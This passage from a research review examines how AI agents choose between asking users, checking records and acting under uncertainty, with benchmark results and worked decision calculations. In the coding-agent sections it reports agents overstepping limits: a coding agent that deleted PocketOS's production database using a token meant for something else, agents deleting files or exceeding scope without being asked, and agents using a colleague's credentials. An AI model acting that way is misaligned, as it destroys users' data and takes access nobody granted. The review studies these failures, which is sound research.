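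An agent can fail at this task in two ways. If it only asks questions, it learns what the traveller means by "later" but also asks her for a ticket number it could have looked up, and the conversation stalls. If it only checks the records, it finds her reservation and the available flights but guesses what "later" means and books the wrong flight. The successful agent asks what she prefers, then uses its tools to check eligibility and availability.

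Li and colleagues use two measures of uncertainty and two thresholds. In theory, the agent could instead treat the problem as a POMDP in which the customer's wishes and the database are both hidden, and compare the value of asking, checking and acting. But that would require listing everything a customer might want and everything a database might contain, which nobody can do.

### Disagreement between interpretations and spread within them

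At each step of the paper's method, PROUR, a language model reads the conversation and writes five interpretations of what the user wants, each independently of the others. For each interpretation, the model proposes four possible next actions, such as a flight search with a particular date. PROUR then combines the valid proposals into one list and uses the model's probabilities to score every action under every interpretation.

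This gives a distribution pₖ(a) over actions for each interpretation k, and their average p̄(a). The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), is 0 if one action is certain and highest if all actions are equally likely. With K interpretations, the two measures are

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ),

spread = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ),

and they add up to H(p̄), the total uncertainty about the next action.

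Suppose there are two interpretations, "this evening" and "tomorrow", and two possible actions. In the first case below, the agent is certain to search this evening's flights under the first interpretation and tomorrow's flights under the second. In the second case, the agent doesn't know the fare rules, so under either interpretation it is evenly split between offering a free change and quoting a fee. The third case is a mixture of the first two. The entropies use natural logarithms.

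| | Probabilities under "this evening" | Probabilities under "tomorrow" | Disagreement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each certain of a different action | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both evenly split | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Each fairly sure of a different action | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

If the disagreement is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. If it isn't, the agent checks the records when the spread is above 0.20 and acts otherwise. It would ask in the first case and check in the second. In the third, both measures are above their thresholds, and the agent asks because disagreement takes priority. A separate model does the checking with read-only tools, so it can't change a booking.

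Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on 240 labelled steps from retail conversations and tested them on 240 steps from airline conversations. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most cases of a given type and raises few false alarms. PROUR scored 74 per cent, averaged over the three choices of asking, checking and acting. The same language model scored 54 per cent with only a prompt telling it to choose among them.

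Both measures concern the next action, so the agent doesn't ask about every ambiguity. If it has to open the reservation first whatever "later" means, all the interpretations lead to the same next action and it can go ahead. But the measures leave out how much a mistake would matter. If four of the five interpretations point firmly to one action and the fifth points to another, the disagreement is 0.50, so the agent asks, whether a wrong guess would mean a slightly worse seat or a missed wedding. The drinks robot, by contrast, weighed the benefits of asking a question against the drawbacks.

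A wide spread can also occur when no fact is missing. An agent may be evenly split between opening the customer's profile first and opening her reservation first because the order doesn't affect the result. PROUR would then check the records for information it doesn't need.

### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mislead here

Li and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric uncertainty and the spread epistemic uncertainty. In machine learning, aleatoric uncertainty usually means randomness that more information can't reduce, such as the result of the next coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty means a lack of knowledge that more information can reduce. By these definitions, neither measure captures aleatoric uncertainty in the flight example, because the agent can find out what "later" means by asking one question and find out the fare rules with one lookup.

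The labels are also the reverse of those in a widely used formula, which Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) discuss in *Position*, their critique of the two terms. That formula has the same two parts but averages over possible models of the data instead of possible goals. Disagreement between the models counts as epistemic, because more data could show which model is right, and the average spread within them counts as aleatoric. Li and colleagues are aware of the difference and say they use the terms only to mark where the missing information is, following earlier work on ambiguous inputs. Still, an engineer who knew only the usual formula could easily apply the labels backwards and search the records for the meaning of "later" instead of asking the user.

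According to Kirchhof and colleagues, researchers disagree on how to define the terms even outside conversations. They describe a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain possible. The first row of the table has the same form, with goals in place of models.

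In a conversation, the classification also depends on what the agent may still do. If the agent has only what the traveller has said so far, it cannot work out what she means, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If it may ask her, the same uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful elsewhere, such as when choosing training data, as long as researchers define them each time.

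"User-side" and "world-side", which Li and colleagues also use, are better names for this purpose because they show where the agent should look. Some uncertainty remains even after the agent has checked both sources. For example, it can't learn from the traveller or the database whether tomorrow's flight will leave on time, so it has to act without knowing.

### How often each kind of information is missing

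To find out how often each source matters, Li and colleagues examined earlier conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to handle retail and airline requests. A language model, GPT-5.5, labelled each step at which the agent faced uncertainty, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Of 19,022 such steps, 89.1 per cent concerned the environment and 10.9 per cent concerned the user's intentions or preferences. The largest group, with 6,438 steps, involved identifying the right customer, order or reservation. Another 3,880 involved looking up the current state of something, such as a booking.

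These figures count every step equally, so they could understate the importance of preferences. An agent that misunderstands "later" can carry out every lookup correctly and still book the wrong flight. The "world-side" category is also broad, including 1,751 steps where a calculation needed checking and 1,243 where the agent needed to confirm that it had completed its plan. At many of these steps, the agent may already have had all the facts and only needed to check its own work.

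The split between facts and preferences also doesn't always match the split between what the agent can look up in the records and what it must ask the user. When the researchers labelled steps to set the thresholds, they counted a missing email address or order number as world-side because it is a fact. But if the agent doesn't yet know who the customer is, it may only be able to get her email address by asking her.

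### What asking and checking add

Li and colleagues compared PROUR with simpler agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Every agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Agent | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added questions or checks | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Asking only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
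| Checking only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| Both, chosen by a prompted model | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| Both, chosen by PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

Asking only scored higher on average than checking only, although the uncertainty was about the world in nearly nine in ten uncertain steps. One likely reason is that the basic agent can already look things up with its ordinary tools, so a separate check adds less than a well-chosen question. Checking only scored slightly higher than PROUR on airline tasks but lower than no intervention on retail tasks. PROUR had the best average, about three points above asking only. That margin is not large, because one airline task accounts for two percentage points of the airline score in any single run.

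PROUR raised average success from 37.12 to 48.20 per cent when the agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. Most of this gain remained when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the questions instead of the small model that Li and colleagues had trained to do so, with success at 46.90 per cent. The gains were about 11 points with Qwen3-8B as the agent, 15 with the larger Qwen3-32B and 11 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they didn't shrink steadily as the agents improved.

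But PROUR uses much more computation than the basic agent. With five interpretations and four actions for each, it makes 30 model calls to measure the uncertainty at a single step. Limiting it to 16 measurements per conversation gave an average success rate of 29.42 per cent, slightly higher than measuring at every step. The researchers suspect that later questions and checks mostly added redundant information.

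Qwen3-8B simulated all the customers. It worked from a written instruction that contained a fixed goal, and it could answer one question after another. Real customers may get annoyed, leave, change the subject or not know the answer. Even the best agent in these tests failed more than half its tasks, so the experiments show that choosing a source helps weak and middling agents with cooperative users. They don't show how much it would help an agent that already handles most requests correctly.

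### When a lookup makes the question unnecessary

PROUR asks the user before it checks the records whenever both measures are high. Li and colleagues justify this order by noting that the right lookup may depend on what the user wants. For example, an agent can't tell which day's flights to search until it knows which day the traveller has in mind.

But the lookup can also make it unnecessary to ask the user what she meant. Suppose the agent is unsure whether "later" means this evening or tomorrow, and the database would show that only one later flight across both days has free seats. The agent could offer her that flight, and she could accept it or keep her old one.

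The better order depends on how costly the steps are. Suppose a question reduces the payoff by 1 because it takes up the traveller's time, and a search reduces it by 0.1. Asking first and then searching the right day loses 1.1. Searching both days first loses 0.2, plus another 1 if she still has to choose. If q is the probability that only one flight turns up, the expected loss is

0.2 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1.2 − q,

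so searching first is better if q is above 0.1. If "later" could mean any of 20 days, on the other hand, searching them all would lose 2, and the agent should ask first even if it were certain to find only one flight. (In both orders she also has to confirm the change before the agent makes it, which adds the same amount to each.)

A search can help even when it finds several flights. "Would you like the 18:10 or the 21:40?" is easier to answer than "What do you mean by later?", and it limits the traveller's choice to flights that exist.

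PROUR avoids some unnecessary questions because it measures disagreement over the next action. If "later" could mean this afternoon or this evening, both interpretations begin with a search of the same day's flights, so the disagreement is zero and the agent can search before it asks. The agent can still ask unnecessarily when the interpretations call for different searches, even if both are quick and harmless. An action in PROUR includes its details, so searches for two different dates count as disagreement.

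Li and colleagues did not test a version of PROUR with the order reversed. Their prompted model, which was instructed to prefer checking whenever the records could supply the answer, did worse than PROUR, but it was also less accurate at choosing between the options in general. Asking first seems a sensible default when there are many possible lookups or when each one is slow. For one or two quick, read-only searches, the calculation favours looking first. Bookings are different because the agent may not be able to undo them, so acting on a guess does more harm, as it does for the coding agents in the next section.

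### Search agents that keep searching

Agents that search the web face the same choice when a user's description fits several things. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this called DiscoBench. Each of its 211 tasks, most of them in Chinese, is a chain of questions in which each answer leads to the next. The researchers introduced ambiguities at 463 points, for example by removing a detail that distinguished one film from others by the same director. The agent can search, ask or answer at any time. If it asks a suitable question, a simulated user gives it a prepared clue.

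The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, completed 43.1 per cent of the tasks. Ambiguity accounted for much of the difficulty. For example, Gemini-3.1-Pro completed 40.8 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, but 81.0 per cent when the questions were unambiguous. Telling ten models to watch for ambiguity raised their average F1 score for detecting it from 45.3 to 64.9 per cent, but raised the average share of tasks they completed only from 28.6 to 33.7 per cent.

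Tao and colleagues also compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous points. Models got past these points 93.4 per cent of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5 per cent when they guessed without much searching, and 51.9 per cent when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues think that a model that keeps searching has often detected several candidates but fails to ask the user about them. Another search can't help if all the candidates fit the description, because only the user knows the missing detail.

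The models chose when to search and when to ask, so part of the difference may reflect how hard each ambiguity was. A hard ambiguity could lead to both more searches and more wrong guesses. The benchmark also favours asking, because the researchers kept only ambiguities that a single clue from the user could resolve. Even so, a gap of about 40 points is hard to explain by difficulty alone, and every model showed a similar one.

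These results support asking, but they don't show that asking should come first, because the published success rates don't include models that asked before they searched. In some tasks, an agent could hardly have known what to ask without searching. At 125 of the 463 points, the user's description contained a factual error, such as a wrong date, which the agent has no reason to question until it finds a source that contradicts it. The models noticed these errors more easily than they noticed ambiguous descriptions, because a wrong candidate can fit an ambiguous description without contradicting any of it.

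The ambiguities in DiscoBench concern which thing the user means, and each has one correct answer. Tao and colleagues leave ambiguity about users' tastes to later work. A user who asks for "a good film for tonight" may not have a particular film in mind, in which case no prepared clue could identify the right one.

### Asking the model how clear the request is

PROUR needs many model calls and access to the probabilities a model gives to its words, which many commercial providers don't offer. An agent can avoid both requirements by rating its own uncertainty in the same response as its action, but a single rating is of limited use. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three common scores, including stated confidence, on a newer version of τ-bench with two models. Across the models and types of task, failed conversations were scored as more uncertain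 than successful ones between 47 and 69 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. Even an accurate score of this kind would not show whether the agent should ask the user or check the records.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent give two ratings. One is its confidence that its chosen action will help complete the task. The other, called request uncertainty, is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user has left open something she probably cares about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent asks for clarification if request uncertainty is 0.5 or more.

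Request uncertainty in Matsnev's method differs from the disagreement in PROUR because it concerns the whole request. If a household robot is told to "put a mug somewhere", its request uncertainty should immediately be at least 0.5. In PROUR, the robot could first look for a mug, since every interpretation begins with that. In Matsnev's method, low confidence in an action doesn't lead to a separate check, so only uncertainty about the user's request has its own response.

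Matsnev tested the method with five language models on shopping and household tasks, half of which he had made incomplete. On the household tasks, its average F1 score for asking about incomplete requests was 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence rating, and 36 per cent higher than with a method that also shows the agent its earlier ratings.

These relative gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks. If half the requests are incomplete, such an agent catches all of them and is right half the time, which gives it an F1 score of 0.67. Matsnev's method had an average F1 score of about 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. Its advantage on the household tasks was clearer in accuracy, since it made the right decision about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always asking. On the shopping tasks, it was right about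 49 per cent of the time. The models also differed widely on the shopping tasks, where GLM-4.7 caught 83 per cent of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 caught only about 11 per cent.

The extra rating may also distract the agent. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, task success was 28.6 per cent with a single confidence rating, 27.8 per cent when the agent could also see its earlier ratings, and 27.0 per cent with request uncertainty added. These differences are small, but a method meant to prevent mistakes should not reduce success. Matsnev found conversations in which the agent discussed at length whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the action. In the tests with GPT-5.1, all the methods also produced confidence ratings that were higher than the actual success rate.

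### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

An agent that has decided to ask still has to choose the question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to write questions by rewarding it for how much the answer reveals about the user's goal. During training, the goal G is available as a text of L tokens, or pieces of words. If x is the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, the reward is

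R = (1/L) [ log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x) ],

where P is the probability that the model gives to the text of the goal. If the goal were a single token and the answer raised its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward would be log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. An answer that revealed nothing would earn 0, the same as not asking. An answer that confused the model and lowered the probability to 0.4 would earn about −0.22.

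During training, the simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions. Otherwise, the model could learn the user's whole goal by asking "Anything else?" every time.

Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents on the same retail and airline tasks that Li and colleagues later used. Average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, it rose from 15.4 to 17.8 per cent, with 1.3 questions per task. Before training, the same small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and success was 14.9 per cent, slightly lower than with no questions. Rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good lowered success further, to 13.2 per cent.

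The gain with Qwen3-8B is modest for a test of 165 tasks. Without questions, the same agent scored 17.4 per cent in Li and colleagues' tests and 15.4 per cent in Deng and colleagues', so the two baselines differ by nearly as much as the improvement. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at an intermediate limit and then levelled off or fell.

Asking about the goal could not have prevented most of the agent's failures. When Deng and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B agent the complete goal at the start, it still succeeded in only 18 per cent of the tasks. It evidently had other problems, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading the records.

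Li and colleagues extended the reward to record checks. The question writer still earns a reward when asking the user makes her goal more predictable, and it now also earns one when checking the records makes the correct next action, which the benchmark also supplies, more predictable. With this training, a question writer with 1.7 billion parameters raised PROUR's average success from 22.51 to 28.17 per cent, close to the 28.80 per cent that the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached in the same role without this training.

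The reward for asking the user counts every detail of her goal, whether or not it affects what the agent should do, so it measures information gain rather than the value of information. Suppose the traveller's goal mentions that she likes window seats, but the only later flight has one seat left. A question about seats would earn a reward because it makes the text of her goal more predictable, although the answer could not change the booking. The reward for checks is closer to what the agent needs because it depends on the next action.

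The reward also doesn't penalize the agent for taking up the user's time. The trained model asks few questions because poor ones earn zero or negative reward, but a question that reveals a trivial detail still earns more than not asking. Deng and colleagues recommend that a deployed agent ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. The agent would need an estimate of that burden to apply this rule, and the simulated users in these experiments could not provide one.

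## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

A coding agent that guesses wrongly can do far more damage than a customer-service agent that books the wrong flight, because it runs commands on the computers a business depends on, often without anyone approving each one. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A production database holds the live data customers use. The agent's task concerned only the staging environment, where programmers try out changes.

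The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it also worked for deletions. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the live data and the backups stored with it.

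Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent used a token from the user's machine to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to pick. PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup. In *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data from its own disaster backups or other internal copies, and Crane confirmed the recovery the following Monday.

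### Two gaps in what the agent knew

Some of what the agent didn't know was about the system, including whether the volume served only the staging environment, whether the deletion could be undone and whether the backups would survive. It could have looked some of this up. A Railway employee quotes the documentation for the same command in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support forum thread about an earlier deletion. The documentation warned that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the command took effect immediately.

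The agent also didn't know what it was allowed to do. It couldn't have learned from a Railway manual whether Crane would accept a deletion as the fix for a mismatched credential, or whether it could use a token that PocketOS had created for something else. The token worked, but this fact about the system didn't give the agent permission to use it. Even if the volume had held only staging data, the agent would still have deleted it without being asked.

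Asking alone might not have prevented the loss. If the agent had asked to delete "the staging volume", someone at PocketOS could easily have agreed, since the question would have repeated the agent's mistake. Crane didn't know what the token could do either. The agent needed to find out what the volume contained before asking to delete it.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That fits the known facts, but it is weak evidence of what caused the action, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. The rule's purpose clearly covers the deletion, but its wording doesn't, because deleting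 a storage volume is not a git command. The proxy reward in the lava example had a similar gap, since it left out lava.

### Changing only the instruction

A single incident can't show how often agents do this, or which missing detail matters most. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces UnderspecBench, a benchmark with 69 families of tasks from running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

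Within each family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. It varies in three ways:

- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to one the agent has to work out from context.
- Target has four levels, from an object's full name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels. The instruction places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system.

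This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total. A program compares the environment before and after each run. For example, if the agent should delete one old branch, deleting only that branch counts as a safe success. Deleting a different branch counts as a wrong target, and deleting the right one with a command that is broader or more destructive than necessary counts as exceeding the scope. Every run in which the agent acted is classified either as a safe success or as crossing at least one of these boundaries.

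| Change in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Blast radius, from small to large | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

The agents acted somewhat less often when the target was vague, but not nearly enough to offset their worse guesses. Multiplying the two columns shows that they crossed a boundary in about 23 per cent of all runs with the clearest target and 54 per cent with the vaguest. Ji and colleagues report from the logs that agents picked a plausible object from the surrounding files instead of confirming which one the user meant. Vague intent did less harm, because an agent that knows which object the user means can often work out what to do with it.

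Even with a precise target, the agents crossed a boundary in nearly a third of their actions, far more often by exceeding the scope (31.4 per cent) than by acting on the wrong object (9.6 per cent).

The averages in the last row show that agents were hardly less likely to act on production systems. Some of this may be justified, since blast radius should matter mainly when the instruction is unclear. An agent that is certain what its user wants has little reason to hesitate just because the system is important. But only one in 16 combinations of intent and target was fully clear, and in many of the others a careful agent would have acted noticeably less often on production systems.

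The type of system also affected the results. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs on the seven kinds of task that usually change one self-contained object, compared with 59.8 per cent for deployment and traffic control and 77.2 per cent for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend because few tasks support it. A change to a traffic rule can affect services not mentioned in the instruction, so an agent has to know how the system works as well as what the user wants to stay within scope.

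### More questions without fewer violations

Ji and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results to it. The combinations differed greatly in how often they acted and how often they asked.

| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, share of acted runs | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Ended by asking the user |
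|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 55.8% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 58.5% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 67.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 56.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 55.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The study's abstract reports boundary crossings in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of "runs", but this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. The difference matters when comparing models. When DeepSeek-v4 acted, it crossed a boundary no more often than Haiku did in Claude Code, but it crossed boundaries in many more runs overall because it acted far more often and almost never asked.

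The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they did not consistently ask more as the intent became vaguer. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2 per cent of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1 per cent at the third level and 49.6 per cent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, since it can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. A larger blast radius indicates danger but doesn't show the agent which fact is missing.

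The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues think this is because Codex makes asking more prominent by offering it as a tool, but they did not test this separately. They recommend harnesses with such a tool, but it is probably not enough. In their results, Codex-5.1-mini crossed boundaries in almost the same share of all runs in both harnesses, while its safe successes fell from 25.3 per cent in OpenCode to 15.5 per cent in Codex. The extra questions may have come largely in cases where the agent would otherwise have acted correctly or done nothing. In practice, some of them could still have led to a success once the user replied, but the benchmark doesn't credit this.

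The agents ran commands without human confirmation, in containers that imitate real systems. Ji and colleagues describe the results as a stress test of unattended agents, not a forecast of how often incidents will occur at companies that review commands. Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini are the small models of their families. The averages over all combinations give DeepSeek-v4 extra weight, which makes the agents look more inclined to act than equal weighting would.

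### How much a mistake would matter

An agent that weighed its uncertainty would take into account how much damage its action could do. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure which branch its user wants deleted. Deleting the right branch is worth 10 to her, and a question takes up time worth 3. If her answer makes clear which branch she means, asking is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

If deleting the wrong branch loses 1, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, so the agent should act. If it loses 100, acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent should ask. The agent is equally sure in both cases. With confidence p and a loss of L from a mistake, acting is better than asking when

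p > (7 + L) / (10 + L).

The agent must therefore be more than 73 per cent sure when a mistake loses 1, and more than 97 per cent sure when a mistake loses 100. PROUR, the method in the previous section that splits uncertainty by source, would use the same threshold in both cases.

The agent may not know L, as in the PocketOS case. Suppose it thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the branch is used only for tests, where a mistake loses 1, and a 5 per cent chance that a production system depends on it, where a mistake loses 100. The average loss from a mistake is 5.95, so acting is worth 8 − 0.2 × 5.95 = 6.81, slightly less than asking. But if the agent can find out which it is for 0.1, it can act in the first case and ask in the second. This is worth

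0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × 7 − 0.1 = 7.66,

which is better than acting or asking straight away. Here the agent checks a fact about the system in order to decide whether it needs to ask about the user's wishes.

Whether the agent should ask also depends on whether its action can be undone. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its API, the interface that the agent used. If a similar delay reduced the loss from 100 to 4, acting would be worth 7.2 and the agent would no longer need to ask. The delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time.

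The calculation is reliable only if its numbers are accurate. If an agent claims to be 80 per cent sure but is right only 60 per cent of the time, acting is worth 5.6 even when a mistake loses just 1, so it should have asked. The calculation also assumes that the agent does the job properly once it has its answer. In UnderspecBench, only 67.9 per cent of actions were safe when the target was clearest. If the agent asks and then succeeds at that rate, with 100 at stake, the result is worth 6.79 − 32.1 − 3, or about −28, compared with 0 for leaving the branch alone. The 67.9 per cent includes runs with vague intent, so a full answer might help more than this suggests, but with so much at stake it seems safer for a person to approve the exact command. Ji and colleagues likewise recommend keeping a human in the loop for deployment, traffic and capacity.

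### Taking silence as permission

Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) compares how agents behave when a prompt lists these limits and when it doesn't. In one scenario, a user casually asks for a directory to be tidied. The directory contains two junk items, two project files and ".env.old", which holds the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, whereas a cautious agent would have removed the junk and asked about the rest.

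Each scenario comes in two versions that differ only in whether the prompt includes a block headed "Scope of consent", which states what the agent may do. In an early test, Claude Code never overstepped with the block but did so in 17.1 per cent of scenarios without it. That percentage and the published significance level are consistent with 13 failures in 76 pairs of runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In the full benchmark, which has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, removing the block raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model compared across products.

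Claude Code could evidently respect written limits, but without them it often acted as if anything not forbidden was allowed. Qu and colleagues also argue that a test that states the limits in the prompt measures whether an agent can follow them, not whether it can infer them. They included a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without overstepping and a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer violations than a scripted careless one.

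The product mattered more than the missing text. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the product. A product that stops more often has fewer opportunities to overstep, so its low rate doesn't prove that it judges limits better. Still, the result shows that a company can reduce the risk without changing the model.

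### Mistakes after a clear instruction

Some violations have little to do with missing information. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with direct instructions, such as to write a named function, delete a given file or move a function to another file. The benchmark has about 7,400 samples based on 115 real code repositories and measures 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including changing text that the agent should have preserved, deleting files without being asked and altering the computer's setup.

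In the worst results, agents failed to read the right files in 98.5 per cent of cases and compromised the environment in 53 per cent. The first measure also counts reading more files than necessary as a failure. When agents wrote code, their failure rate on this measure was between 22 and 33 per cent. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average misbehaviour rate of 3.8 per cent on these tasks, while the other combinations averaged between 6.9 and 19.4 per cent.

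The results on deletions are more relevant to the PocketOS case. On file-management tasks, the open-source agents smolagents and OpenHands wrongly deleted files in 8 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A clarifying question would probably not have prevented many of these errors, since the instruction already named the file or function. Do and colleagues call them "action-control failures", meaning that the agent misuses its tools even though it has the knowledge it needs.

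Their remedy, CODE-KIT, gives agents special-purpose tools and written guidelines about common mistakes. It reduced misbehaviour by 52 per cent for smolagents and 32 per cent for OpenHands, and the agents also completed more tasks. This supports the idea that better tools help, but the overall reductions don't separate the effect of the tools from that of the guidelines, so they can't rule out that missing knowledge contributed to the misbehaviour.

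### Asking too much

An agent could avoid most wrong guesses by asking about everything, but answering could take its user as much effort as doing the work. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in *LHAW*, studied when a question is worth the interruption. They took long tasks from three existing benchmarks, removed information from the instructions and ran agents on the incomplete versions. They classed a task as outcome-critical if the agents consistently failed without the missing information, divergent if they sometimes succeeded, and benign if they reliably succeeded. This produced 285 incomplete tasks.

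Testing a gap this way is better than judging the wording, because an instruction can look vague and still have only one sensible reading. The classification depends on which agents the researchers used, since one agent may guess a detail that another can't. The test also measures only whether the task succeeds, so a gap that looks benign could still matter if a rare failure deletes a database.

When the agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details, they recovered much of the lost performance, though usually not all of it. GPT-5.2 asked far more often than the other models and gained a great deal. On software repairs, it did as well as with complete instructions. But it gained less per question than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which asked more selectively. Pu and colleagues conclude that the strongest agents gain the most from each question.

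That conclusion depends on the value of the time each question takes. Suppose one agent asks a single question and gains 4, while another asks five and gains 10. The first gains 4 per question and the second only 2. If each question takes up time worth 1, the second agent does better, ending up with 5 to the first agent's 3. If each takes up time worth 2, the first does better, with 2 to the second's 0. They do equally well at 1.5. The agent therefore has to know how busy its user is, and it may have to infer this too. Pu and colleagues tested this with descriptions of users ranging from readily available supervisors to busy executives, and the agents asked more when the user seemed to have time.

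### Newer models in real projects

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three more recent models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They cut 100 real programming sessions off partway through and had another language model continue each one as the user. This kept the tests realistic. When a language model compared the tests with other real sessions, it judged the test to be the real one about as often as it did the original session, and none of the tested models stated outright that it was being tested.

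On a scale from 1 to 10, the average severity of overstepping was 1.4 to 1.5, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score. Overstepping depended more on the scenario than on the model. In one scenario, the user asked only questions such as "why is this slow?", and Lim and Neo recorded whether the model changed anything. Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. A user who asks why a program is slow may well want it fixed, but she may want to understand the problem first, and a short reply would let her choose whether to have it fixed.

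In another scenario, which resembled the PocketOS incident, the model's own credentials failed and a colleague's valid ones were in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credentials in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Even at 1 in 100, a company whose agents faced this situation 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one such use, if the sessions were independent.

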